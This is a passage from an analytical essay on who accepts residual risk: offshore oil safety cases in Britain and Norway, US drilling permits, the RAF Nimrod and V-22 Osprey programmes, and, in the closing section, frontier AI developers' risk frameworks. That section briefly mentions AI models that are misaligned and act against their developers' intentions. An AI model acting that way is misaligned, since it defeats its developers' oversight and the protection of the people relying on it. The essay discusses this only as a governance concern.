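The current rules are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. A safety case must contain enough detail to demonstrate that:

- the operator's management system will ensure compliance with safety law and control the work of contractors
- the operator has adequate arrangements for auditing that system
- it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident
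- it has assessed the risks and has taken, or will take, suitable measures to control them

The operator of a production platform must submit the safety case at least six months before starting, and the owner of a mobile drilling rig must do so at least three months before moving it into place. HSE and the government's energy department judge the case jointly. The operator needs their acceptance again for any material change and must review the whole case at least every five years. It must also have an independent verifier examine the equipment that prevents or limits major accidents.

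Individual wells get lighter treatment because they don't need formal acceptance. A company must normally notify the regulator 21 days before it starts drilling, and it can go ahead unless the regulator objects.

### What acceptance means

HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, which instructs inspectors on an earlier version of the rules, states that acceptance means the safety case makes a reasoned argument and "does not mean that the installation is safe". Inspectors take "demonstrate" to mean "show" rather than "prove", and they do not verify the contents before accepting a case. A British operator could therefore gain acceptance with false data, as Chubu Electric did in Japan, although HSE regards a deliberately misleading case as a serious offence.

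However, under the same instructions, inspectors must treat a case as deficient if further measures to reduce risk are reasonably practicable. To apply this test, an inspector has to judge whether the residual risk is ALARP, which is the judgement the operator is supposed to make. HSE can therefore refuse a case because it disagrees with the operator about the risk.

The operator remains responsible after HSE accepts its safety case. It must still keep risks ALARP and, except in limited circumstances such as an emergency, follow the safety case. If one of its activities significantly increases the risk of a major accident, it must bring the risk back down, stopping work if necessary, and tell the regulator within 24 hours. If it learns of a cheap new safeguard, it can't use HSE's earlier acceptance as a reason not to fit it.

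Running a platform without an accepted case is an offence even if the platform is safe. The rule ensures that the regulator can examine the operator's reasoning before anyone is exposed to the hazard. Some companies objected that onshore chemical plants only had to submit a report. Barrell replied that it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration of safety and then neither accept nor reject it. He added that offshore workers need the extra assurance because they are isolated and an accident can escalate quickly. If the regulator later loses confidence in a case, it can order revisions. If it rejects the revisions, it can suspend the case, and the platform must stop operating.

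Many workers misunderstood this division of responsibility. In a survey of 1,102 offshore workers for HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), more than one in five thought HSE wrote the safety cases, and almost one in four thought the cases were HSE's instructions to companies.

### Norway's self-set limits

In Norway the operator also decides how much risk is acceptable. Under section 9 of the regulations on safety management, operators "shall set acceptance criteria" for major accidents and pollution. Havtil, the Norwegian offshore regulator (called the Petroleum Safety Authority until 2024), quotes this rule in *Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk*. The criteria must cover the workforce as a whole, groups of workers at particular risk, the loss of main safety functions, pollution and harm to third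 parties.

The requirement to consider exposed groups separately matters because an average can hide a dangerous job. Suppose that a platform has 100 workers. Ten drillers each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, and the other 90 each face a chance of 1 in 10,000:

- expected deaths: 10/1,000 + 90/10,000 = 0.019 a year
- average risk: 0.019/100, or about 1 in 5,300 a year

The platform would easily meet a single limit of 1 in 2,000 on the average risk, even though the drillers face twice that level. A separate limit for drillers would reveal the problem, unless the operator set it as high as 1 in 500.

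Norwegian law restricts this freedom by setting some minimum design standards and by requiring operators to reduce risk below their own criteria unless the cost is significantly disproportionate to the reduction. Ersdal, an official at the regulator, has questioned whether the criteria are useful in *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?*, a presentation based on consultants' work for the regulator. He points out that calculated risks depend on what the analyst knows and are not objective. He argues that the goal is to reduce risk and that the criteria are only one method of doing so. A team that has met its limit may stop looking for improvements, or may adjust uncertain assumptions until the calculated risk meets the limit.

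### Consent without approval

A Norwegian operator needs Havtil's consent before certain activities, such as drilling an exploration well, starting to use a platform or running one beyond its design life. Havtil's *When do operators require consent?* explains that consent expresses Havtil's confidence that the company can carry out the activity prudently and within the rules. Consent is not approval of the platform, its equipment or its procedures.

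Mobile rigs can also receive an "acknowledgement of compliance", which covers the rig's technical condition and its owner's management. Havtil bases it on information from the applicant and checks selected areas. An acknowledged rig still needs consent for each job, but the application is simpler. Havtil says in *What is an acknowledgement of compliance (AoC)?* that it avoids approvals because they would transfer responsibility from the companies to the government.

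This does not have to happen. Under British law, a regulator can accept a safety case while the operator keeps its duties. Norway's refusals have the same practical effect as Britain's. In 2024 Havtil denied an acknowledgement to the drilling rig Shelf Drilling Barsk, which was due to start work in May for Equinor, Norway's state-controlled oil company. Offshore Engineer's *Norwegian Authorities Clear Shelf Drilling’s Jack-Up for Work with Equinor* (2024) reported that the rig could not start until Havtil issued the document that autumn. Companies and the public may reasonably treat an acknowledgement as a form of approval, because Havtil can withhold it.

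### Goliat

Goliat is a floating oil platform in the Barents Sea, off northern Norway. The Italian company Eni operated it, and Equinor owned a share of the field. Norway's Office of the Auditor General (2019) used Goliat as one of four case studies in an audit that mainly covered the regulator's work from 2013 to 2017.

Between 2012 and 2017 the regulator repeatedly found breaches of the rules at Goliat. One concerned the control of ignition sources, which means keeping sparks and hot surfaces away from any gas that might leak. When Eni applied to start production, it had misclassified tasks in its management system and did not know exactly how much work remained. The regulator knew this but still consented in January 2016, on condition that the companies finish the planned work and document that they had met specific requirements, including control of ignition sources.

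The regulator then met with the companies to hear about their progress, but it did not ask for the documents or check the platform. The regulator had also involved Equinor in reviewing whether Eni was ready. Equinor's report, which became available after the consent, showed great uncertainty about the ignition work and much left to do. The regulator never asked for the report, and production began in March 2016.

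In September 2017 the regulator received a report of concern about the electrical system on the Goliat platform. It inspected, again found that Eni did not have ignition sources under control, and ordered the company to stop production. The platform had been running for a year and a half by then. Eni had claimed to have corrected the serious breaches, but it had not. The regulator checked the work itself before letting production resume.

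The regulator could have justified refusing consent more easily than closing a working platform, because Eni had to show that it was ready. Once the regulator consented on a promise of later work, it had to find the remaining faults itself. The failure to check mattered more than the form of permission, since a British inspector could have made the same mistake by accepting a safety case with the same promises.

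### The audit's other findings

The other cases showed similar misplaced trust. At Mongstad, an onshore plant run by Equinor, the regulator knew about recurring gas leaks and a large maintenance backlog. When it audited maintenance there in 2016, it examined the management system but not the plant's condition. A serious gas leak occurred later that year. Equinor's investigation found that the company had not corrected all the faults the regulator had identified between 2010 and 2012, and that it had known more about the problems than it told the regulator.

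In 2016 Equinor also had a serious well-control incident on the Songa Endurance drilling rig. The Office of the Auditor General counted five serious incidents between 2004 and 2016 with many of the same underlying causes. After earlier incidents, the regulator had ordered Equinor to work out why its previous measures had failed but had not thoroughly checked whether the company learned anything.

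The regulator rarely used penalties stronger than an order. During the audited period it suspended operations once and never imposed a fine. The auditors concluded that its supervision had "a limited impact" on how the companies in these cases managed safety, but found that the regulator generally followed up incidents and reports of concern well.

The minister responsible replied that the four projects were unusually demanding and did not represent the industry. That is a fair objection to using them to estimate how often supervision fails, because the auditors chose them for their risk and importance. But a regulator that prioritises its work by risk should perform best in such cases. Three of the four also involved Equinor, which was responsible for over 70 per cent of Norway's petroleum activity, so they can't be dismissed as the work of a marginal company.

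The regulator had begun to check more and act more firmly by 2017 and 2018. Frode Alfheim, president of a Norwegian oil workers' union, said in Havtil's *Unions react to audit* that it was already "an obviously firmer and clearer regulator" than at the time of the cases. He said pressure from the regulator and his union had brought big improvements at Goliat. The ministry, however, had no good way to measure the change, because it had been judging the regulator's effect on companies by what the companies said at annual meetings.

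### Did the British regime reduce risk?

HSE tried to measure the effect of its regime in the 1995 interim evaluation by comparing estimated risks on 13 installations before and after planned safety work. Expected deaths fell by about 70 per cent, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the improvement. The other ten together contributed about 0.5 fewer expected deaths a year, or one fewer every 20 years per platform.

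These figures came from the companies' own calculations, and some of the work was still only planned. HSE chose safety cases that contained enough data for a comparison, so the sample may not be typical. It also had no comparison group of platforms without safety cases. HSE said the improvement probably had several causes, including new equipment, commercial pressure and work that companies had begun on their own after Piper Alpha.

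HSE also commissioned Aberdeen University to survey managers at 21 companies. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Of the other 12, ten named Cullen's report as the main influence. The influence of the report can't be fully separated from that of the regulations, because companies that read the report in 1990 knew regulations would follow. The researchers estimated the cost of complying with the regulations at between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

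In the survey of offshore workers, 72 per cent said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing risks. This is weak evidence about the risks themselves, since many of them did not know who wrote the cases.

HSE's questions to the companies are better evidence that it did more than approve documents automatically. By March 1995 it had raised 13 issues that companies had to resolve before acceptance and another 575 that might have prevented acceptance. Companies responded with changes such as new equipment and better fire protection for escape routes. They may also have corrected faults before submitting a case because they expected such questions, and these counts would miss those corrections.

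A later HSE review, *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019), used online surveys, workshops and interviews. Most respondents thought a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. But they were either HSE inspectors or people HSE had recruited through trade associations and a safety body, and people who have spent years working within a system may find it hard to judge the alternatives. Respondents were less enthusiastic about the 2015 changes, which many thought had brought only "minimal improvements". Some complained that safety cases kept growing and were becoming harder to use.

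### Why leak counts don't settle the question

Oil and gas leaks are more useful for measurement than disasters because they happen often. HSE began collecting detailed figures on leaks in October 1992, as Cullen had recommended. The safety case regulations took effect in May 1993, so there is almost no comparable data from before then.

Later counts of leaks rose and fell under essentially the same rules. HSE counted 61 major and significant releases in 2008/09 and 85 in 2009/10. The industry then set itself a target of halving reportable releases in three years and came close. Leaks in Norway also fell sharply during the 2000s, after companies there set their own targets. Safety cases can't explain the Norwegian fall or the British rise. They may have helped reduce British leaks, but so may the targets, closer inspection, new equipment or the closure of old platforms. The counts also depend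 on companies reporting their own leaks.

Disasters are too rare to settle the question either. Suppose that under the old regime Britain would have had a disaster like Piper Alpha once every 25 years on average. It has had none in the 31 years since the safety case regime came fully into force, in November 1995. The chance of such a record would be:

- with no reduction in risk: about 29 per cent
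- with risk halved: about 54 per cent
- with risk cut by 90 per cent, which HSE had predicted was achievable over time: about 88 per cent

The clean record is about three times as likely if HSE's prediction was right as if the regime had no effect. This is some evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show whether safety cases, better inspectors or the industry's memory of Piper Alpha caused it. Hopkins cites a 2006 report for HSE that found no direct evidence that the regime for onshore chemical sites was reducing the risk of major accidents. The researchers had not expected to find any, because such accidents are so rare.

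### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. The well leaked for 87 days. The regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior. MMS leased the seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars a year in rents and royalties. It also wrote the safety rules, approved drilling permits and inspected rigs. Its Gulf office had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities.

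On 16 April, MMS approved BP's procedure for temporarily sealing the well, the same day BP submitted it. The procedure called for replacing heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater to an unusual depth before setting the upper cement plug. This removed weight that had been holding back the oil and gas, and left the crew more dependent on the cement at the bottom of the well. That cement had failed, and the crew and BP's managers on the rig misread clear signs of the failure in a pressure test. No federal rule required the test or explained how to interpret it.

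MMS had therefore approved the step without examining the judgement its safety depended on. American regulators did not assess a company's overall plan for managing hazards before work began. In effect, BP accepted the residual risk, while the permit made it seem that the government had examined it.

The conflict between revenue and safety was real, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to the accident. An agency with no interest in royalties could still have approved the procedure if it had too few engineers and no rule on pressure tests. Over time, the conflict probably made it harder for MMS to get the staff and rules it needed. MMS had been considering mandatory safety management systems since the early 1990s but left them voluntary for years, as the industry preferred. Britain before Piper Alpha and Japan before Fukushima had also put safety inspectors in departments that promoted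 the industry, and each country separated the two after its disaster. The Interior Department did the same, dividing MMS's work among three new bodies by October 2011.

British rules would have required BP to notify the regulator of material changes to its well plan, with a report from an independent well examiner. This might have caught the problem, but regulatory review did not prevent the Montara blowout off Australia in August 2009. Australia already had safety cases for offshore installations, and a separate regulator approved well plans. An official inquiry found that this regulator had done little more than tick boxes.

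### Should America import safety cases?

A presidential commission on the Macondo blowout recommended in January 2011 that the United States develop something similar to the North Sea's safety cases. The country adopted only part of the idea. Offshore companies had to analyse their hazards and set up safety management systems, but they did not need a regulator's acceptance before starting work. Hopkins quotes James Watson, head of the new offshore safety agency, as saying in 2012 that "we will do very few audits ourselves". Watson feared that companies would leave safety to the government if it did more.

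Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, opposed importing the British system in her 2011 article *Lessons from the North Sea*. She objected partly to its secrecy, because the regulator and the company discuss a safety case in private, whereas American rule-making lets outsiders read and challenge proposed rules. British workers have some protection because operators must keep the safety case on the platform and consult safety representatives about it. People who fish or live along the coast have no such access, though they also bear the risk of a spill. A regulator could publish much of a safety case without revealing trade secrets or helping saboteurs, so secrecy is a reason to change the British model rather than reject it.

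Steinzor also objected to how much risk the British tolerate. HSE's upper limit for workers is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, or about 1 in 23 over a 45-year career. The American workplace safety agency, OSHA, treats a 1 in 1,000 risk over a career as significant enough to justify regulation. The British limit is about 44 times that threshold.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Britain. Its figure is a ceiling, and the ALARP duty still applies below it. OSHA's figure triggers regulation, but the rules that follow can leave a higher risk if industry can't feasibly do better. The American offshore rules also set no numerical limit on the overall risk of a major accident. Still, Steinzor's point is a good one where the regulator is weak, because the ceiling may then be the only limit a company takes seriously.

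Hopkins responds to critics who fear that companies will choose their own level of acceptable risk. He says that the British regulator relies on good practice, and that safety cases do not replace technical standards, because the operator must name the standards it will follow and the regulator can then enforce them. But he defends the regime only where it has a skilled, independent and well-funded regulator, an involved workforce and a legal duty to reduce risk. He thought the United States lacked such a regulator and such a duty.

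These conditions make the argument for safety cases more realistic but harder to test. If a safety case regime fails, its defenders can blame a weak regulator, as Hopkins does with the Nimrod. But a skilled and independent regulator might also have made American drilling permits work much better. Britain introduced safety cases and a stronger regulator at the same time, so we can't tell from its record how much each contributed.

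The workforce condition has often been the weakest in practice. In the 1995 survey, 19 per cent of British safety representatives did not seem to know that managers had to consult them on safety cases. Yet people close to the work may notice problems that a document does not show. At Goliat, years of audits and meetings had not stopped production, and the inspection that finally did began with a report of concern. In the 2019 review, Burger found general support for adding confidential reporting of safety concerns to the British safety case regulations.

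## Military aircraft: commanders and managers who accept risk

Most armed forces have no outside regulator like the one that can keep an oil platform from starting production. They buy, maintain and fly their own aircraft, and one of their own officers or officials decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Britain changed who makes that decision after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. The United States requires larger risks to be accepted by more senior officials, but the managers of the V-22 Osprey did not put a known gear defect through that process until after a crash had killed eight people.

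### Who signed for the Nimrod

Nimrod XV230 caught fire on 2 September 2006, minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who reviewed the loss for the government, reported in 2009 that leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct near the right wing. Engineers had created the danger in stages over twenty years by fitting the duct, extending its use and adding air-to-air refuelling.

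The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case that should have found this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis. A project team in the ministry managed the fleet's engineering and had to accept the work. The team had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's main criticisms of BAE. The company left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and the fire hazard around the duct (H73) was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE still gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that the work was complete and ready to sign off.

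Everyone who signed relied on somebody else. The project team treated BAE's reports as finished and took QinetiQ's support as a sign that an independent expert had checked them. QinetiQ had not read the reports, and it sent a poorly briefed employee to the meeting where the team accepted them. Within the team, the wing commander who signed off the safety case had left most of the task to a more junior safety manager. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the review's finding that he had "failed to check carefully".

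The team then rated the outstanding hazards itself. It classed H73 as tolerable because it assumed a fuel leak there was improbable, although the ageing Nimrods often leaked. The ministry therefore recorded a decision to accept this risk, but nobody involved had properly assessed it.

BAE responded to the review by saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That may be true of the fire, but the criticism of the safety case still applies, because BAE had left a catastrophic hazard open whether or not that hazard destroyed XV230.

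Haddon-Cave also blamed financial cuts and constant reorganisation in the ministry. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists the faults he saw in safety cases, including too little input from operators, neglect of ageing, and a tendency to write the case to reach the desired answer. People assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. QinetiQ's independence did not help, because the project team was its customer and QinetiQ had no power to refuse the aircraft.

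### Duty holders with names

Britain responded by moving the decision from the project team to the commanders of the people who fly. Military aviation now has three levels of duty holder, each personally accountable for risk to life:

- a delivery duty holder, typically a group captain who commands an air station
- an operating duty holder, typically an air vice-marshal who commands a group
- a senior duty holder, the head of the service

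Each duty holder must be satisfied that the risks are tolerable and ALARP. A station commander who can't achieve this with the money and powers available must pass the risk up to the next level, and restrict or stop the flying if it can't safely continue in the meantime. The head of the service can refer a risk to the defence secretary. Engineers in the project teams still judge whether the design is airworthy and advise the commander, but they do not accept the risk on the commander's behalf.

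The Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which the Ministry of Defence set up in 2010, writes the rules, audits compliance and assesses new designs. It can restrict or withdraw an organisation's approval, but it does not accept the risk of flying. The MAA is part of the ministry but outside the commanders' chain of command.

Duty holders do stop some flying. In April 2014 the Royal Air Force grounded all its air cadet gliders because it could not be sure they were airworthy. Most cadets could not glide for at least two years, and the air force later withdrew one of the two glider types permanently. The decision was easier than most because many of the passengers were children and no military operation needed the gliders.

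Commanders have more trouble when a risk is expensive to reduce. In July 2012 two Tornado jets collided over the Moray Firth in Scotland, killing three people. The official inquiry listed the lack of a collision warning system as a contributing factor. The ministry had been considering one since the 1990s. Duty holders could pass the risk upwards, but a station or group commander could not buy and fit a new system for the whole fleet. Making an officer accountable does little good if somebody else controls the budget, unless the officer is prepared to stop flying until the money arrives.

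### The American rule

The American system is more mechanical. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, its standard for system safety, rates each hazard by how severe the resulting accident could be and how likely it is. A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable somebody, do irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. The two ratings give a risk level:

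| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The level then determines who must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), these officials are:

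- high risk: the top acquisition official of the service or of the whole department
- serious risk: a program executive officer, who oversees several related programmes, or an official at that level
- medium or low risk: the manager of the programme

A representative of the equipment's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. The representative must be at a level equivalent to that of the official accepting the risk. AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document* also quotes a rule that officials must accept a risk again if experience in service shows it is higher or lower than they had thought.

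These ranks make it harder for a junior manager to accept a grave risk quietly. But the standard defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate official "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". It calls for programmes to reduce risk within the limits of cost, time and military usefulness, but sets no maximum, so a sufficiently senior official can accept any risk. The officials who sign also work in acquisition, where their main job is to deliver and support the equipment, much as it was for the Nimrod project team.

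### One hazard in the matrix

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. A gearbox drives each of its two rotors. The steel in the gears sometimes contains a tiny impurity, called an inclusion, from which a crack can grow. The aircraft's managers are at the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which runs the programme for the Marine Corps, the Air Force and the Navy. NAVAIR assessed this hazard in December 2024, in a document seen by The Air Current, an aviation news site:

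- severity: a broken gear can bring down the aircraft, so "catastrophic"
- estimated frequency: up to 7.45 catastrophic failures per million flight hours
- boundary between "remote" and "improbable": 1 per million flight hours
- probability: "remote"
- risk level: serious, so a program executive officer must accept it with the users' agreement

The choice of estimate can change the rank of the person who signs. NAVAIR expected gears made from purer steel to cut the risk by 85 per cent. The fleet had also had one crash and two near misses from inclusions in about 800,000 flight hours, an observed rate of 3.75 per million. After the change of steel, the two figures would become:

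- from NAVAIR's estimate: 7.45 × 0.15, or about 1.1 per million, still serious
- from the observed rate: 3.75 × 0.15, or about 0.6 per million, which is medium

NAVAIR used the higher figure and concluded that the risk would stay serious "for the foreseeable future". A less careful programme could have used the lower figure, which would have allowed its own manager to accept the risk. Since 2023, NAVAIR has reduced the temptation to do this by also asking users to agree to medium risks that could be catastrophic.

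Another weakness of the matrix is that officials accept hazards one at a time. NAVAIR's comprehensive review of the V-22, published in December 2025, listed 12 unresolved risks in the "catastrophic" and "remote" box, according to The Air Current. If each were only just above the box's lower probability limit, together they would cause a catastrophe every 83,000 flight hours. The actual rate is lower, with three catastrophic outcomes from these hazards in more than 840,000 hours, but nobody had to accept the combined risk. The review found that NAVAIR does not regularly revisit an aircraft's certification to assess how much risk has accumulated since.

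### The risks that "were not processed"

The Osprey's gear defect had been causing cracks since 2006, and NAVAIR's review counted 22 cracked gears. Yet according to Associated Press' *Navy investigation finds Osprey safety issues were allowed to grow for years* (2025), the programme office did not formally assess or accept the overall risk until March 2024, about four months after an Air Force Osprey crashed near the Japanese island of Yakushima.

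The Air Current obtained earlier assessments of the problem by Bell, one of the two manufacturers, and a transcript of the Air Force's interview with the programme's head of safety. The official confirmed that assessments in 2012, 2014 and 2020 had identified serious risks. An investigator asked whether the Air Force had accepted the risks identified in 2014 and 2020. The official did not know of any acceptance and said, "Those risks were not processed."

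Bell's calculations assumed that pilots would land promptly if a detector found metal chips in the gearbox oil. But the flight manual left much of the decision to the pilots, and nobody had told them about the defect. The crew at Yakushima received five early warnings of chips and then a more urgent one, but saw no other sign of trouble. They flew on, and the gearbox failed 49 minutes after the first warning. Boeing had relied on a similar assumption about pilots' reactions when it classified the software fault in the 737 MAX.

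If the programme had followed the acceptance rule, a senior Air Force representative would have had to agree to the risk, and so would have known about it. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command concluded that poor communication had limited the chances to reduce the risk at unit level. He also blamed the pilot's decision to continue. It is less certain that an informed crew would have landed in time, because most chip warnings have harmless or slow-moving causes. In the five years to 2023, inclusions caused only 2 per cent of the gearbox removals prompted by chips.

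### How long the risks stayed open

GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), published the same day as NAVAIR's review, found that the programme had closed 45 risk assessments but had not fully responded to another 34. Six of the 34 covered general hazards of military flying, such as bird strikes, which the services had accepted for the life of the aircraft. The other 28 covered serious or medium risks specific to the Osprey. Their median age was about nine years, and 17 had been unresolved for six to 14 years.

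The Associated Press reports that catastrophic risks had stayed unresolved for more than ten years on average, compared with six for the Navy's other aircraft. These figures do not show how many serious risks an official had formally accepted, because "unresolved" covers risks that officials had accepted, risks that the programme considered controlled, and risks that nobody had dealt with. Once an official has accepted a risk, a programme can leave it unresolved for years without breaking the rule, even if a better safeguard becomes affordable. A British duty holder would have to keep checking whether the risk was still ALARP.

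One of the serious risks was that the clutch between the engine and the gearbox could slip and then suddenly grip again. The programme first saw this in 2010 and rated it as serious, but did not fully understand the cause. In June 2022 this caused a Marine Corps Osprey to crash in California, killing five marines. Although the programme had rated the hazard correctly, it had not put an effective safeguard in place in the 12 years before the crash. In 2023 it limited how many hours the part could fly before mechanics replaced it.

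Some risks never reached anyone with the authority to accept them. In *Osprey Aircraft*, her testimony to Congress for GAO, Moldafsky (2026) explains that the programme's risk process covered only the aircraft and its systems. Units had repeatedly raised overworked mechanics and inexperienced crews as leading safety concerns. The programme office considered these out of scope because each service manages its own personnel, so nobody analysed them as risks. But human error during operations made up 138 of the 242 causes that the services reported for serious accidents, almost twice as many as equipment failure.

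### The accident record

Four fatal Osprey accidents between 2022 and 2023 killed 20 people. Over the aircraft's whole history, 65 people had died in accidents by July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. GAO compared rates of serious accidents, which include any with at least $600,000 of damage:

| Service | 2015–2022, per 100,000 flight hours | 2023–2024, per 100,000 flight hours | Increase |
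|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps | 8.58 | 13.93 | 62% |
| Air Force | 50.58 | 88.74 | 75% |

The Navy, which has flown its version only since 2021, had no serious accidents in this period. The increases in the other two services are based on 18 accidents in two years, so some of the increase may be due to chance. The Air Force version also flies special operations, often in demanding conditions, which makes its rate hard to compare with the Marine Corps' rate.

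Defenders of the aircraft point out that the Marine Corps version has a lower accident rate than the fleet average, which Air Force Times considers accurate. But GAO found that it was among the ten worst of 21 naval aircraft in nine of ten years. The two comparisons may include different classes of accident. Either way, the accident rate does not show whether the right official had accepted each risk, because both careful and reckless decisions can turn out well or badly.

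### The services' response

When NAVAIR (2025) published its review, it said the aircraft was still airworthy "under established controls". It made 32 recommendations, which the services agreed to carry out. In February 2026, NAVAIR's commander and the program executive officer told Congress that 24 were closed, five were due for completion that year and three were being monitored (Dougherty and Walsh, 2026, *V-22 Program Update*). The services had also set up a forum of senior leaders to oversee Osprey safety across all three versions.

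Dougherty and Walsh also defended the programme's longer record, saying that it had eliminated 29 safety risks over 20 years and downgraded five more. They reported that aircraft with the new limit on the clutch part had flown over 127,000 hours without another such failure. This suggests that the programme could reduce serious risks once it had identified a measure, and makes the 12 years before the limit harder to defend.

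The new gearboxes will take longer. NAVAIR's review expected to finish fitting the purer steel in 2033 and to resolve the clutch problem fully in 2034. Walsh, however, told Congress that every V-22 would have new gearboxes by 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with Every Planned V-22 Fix*, which also reports deliveries of 12 gearboxes a month. The numbers do not support the earlier date:

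- aircraft in service: 323 + 53 + 41 = 417
- gearboxes needed, at two each: 834
- time at 12 a month: about 70 months, or until late 2031

Deliveries would have to roughly triple to meet Walsh's date. Until the work is finished, crews will fly with a risk that the services have formally accepted.

The Department of Defense agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, which included assigning clear responsibility for resolving known risks. Dougherty and Walsh told Congress in February 2026 that the services were implementing them. GAO still listed all five as open in July 2026.

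### Does a signature change the decision?

Formal acceptance coincided with safer flying rules for the Osprey. After the Yakushima crash, Air Force crews had to land as soon as practical at the first chip warning and as soon as possible at the second. They also had to stay within 30 minutes of a landing site. In December 2024, after another gear failed in flight, NAVAIR added restrictions for aircraft with newer gearboxes, where most inclusion failures occur. Commanders from all three services signed to acknowledge the risk assessment.

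These changes followed accidents, so the signatures may have done little to bring the changes about. The commanders would probably have tightened the rules after eight deaths even without a form to sign. The stronger argument for requiring a signature is that it forces the people who manage an aircraft to tell the people who fly it what might go wrong. The flying units got that information about the gear defect years late.

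The wing commander who signed the Nimrod safety case didn't know what risk he was accepting, so his signature achieved nothing. British duty holders are better placed, since they command the people at risk and can stop the flying. But they still depend on engineers to tell them about hazards, and a commander who needs the aircraft for a mission has reason to believe a reassuring estimate. Personal accountability may also encourage officers to collect documents that would look good at an inquiry.

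### When no outsider can refuse

Only the services that wanted to fly the V-22 had the power to ground it. NAVAIR manages the programme and decides whether the Navy and Marine Corps versions are airworthy, while the Air Force decides for its own version. NAVAIR grounded the whole fleet in December 2023, a week after the Yakushima crash rather than after any of the earlier assessments, and kept it grounded until March 2024.

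An outside regulator with the power to stop flights could have asked in 2014 to see the signed acceptance for the gear risk. It could have noticed that the document did not exist without knowing more about gears than Bell's engineers did. GAO noticed gaps of this kind a decade later, but it can only make recommendations.

Armed forces have good reason to resist such a regulator. A commander in war may have to use an aircraft that no civilian authority would approve, and an outsider can't easily judge whether a rescue or a raid is worth the risk of a gearbox failure. But the Yakushima flight was part of an exercise, and all 18 serious accidents in 2023 and 2024 happened outside combat. A regulator could have the power to refuse routine flights, while commanders keep the right to make recorded exceptions for operations.

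The people on board have few other protections. A marine can't decline a flight because of an open risk assessment, and a 1950 Supreme Court ruling bars American service members from suing their government for injuries that arise from their service. The Associated Press asked NAVAIR whether it had held anyone accountable for the years of delay and received no answer.

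## How AI developers sign off the risk of their own models

The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, mostly accept the residual risk themselves, as the armed forces do with their aircraft. They also write their own frameworks for deciding what risk is acceptable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The frameworks cover catastrophes rather than everyday faults. For example, a model might help somebody make a biological weapon, or it might be misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developer's intentions. European and Californian rules now require large developers to explain how they decide, but the companies still make the decisions.

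### Who decides at each company

Under the 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its own specialists write the report, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment may go ahead. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who help to choose its directors. The board and the trust must approve a report only if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

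OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, explicitly makes that person responsible for accepting any residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence first. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A board committee oversees the decisions, and the board can reverse them.

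Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) defines a set of dangerous abilities, which it calls "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, and the model can go on general release only after a governance body inside Google finds the case adequate.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the assessment | Internal specialists | Technical staff | Technical staff |
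| Advises | Other employees, usually some outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety experts |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person | Internal governance body |
| Can overrule | Board, through its ordinary authority | Board | Google's senior management |
| Changes the framework | Board, after consulting the trust | Company leadership, on the group's advice | The company |

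At Anthropic and OpenAI, top leaders decide whether to accept a model's risk, so a junior manager can't quietly accept a grave one, as one did with the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. But those leaders are also responsible for selling the product.

### A test the company can rewrite

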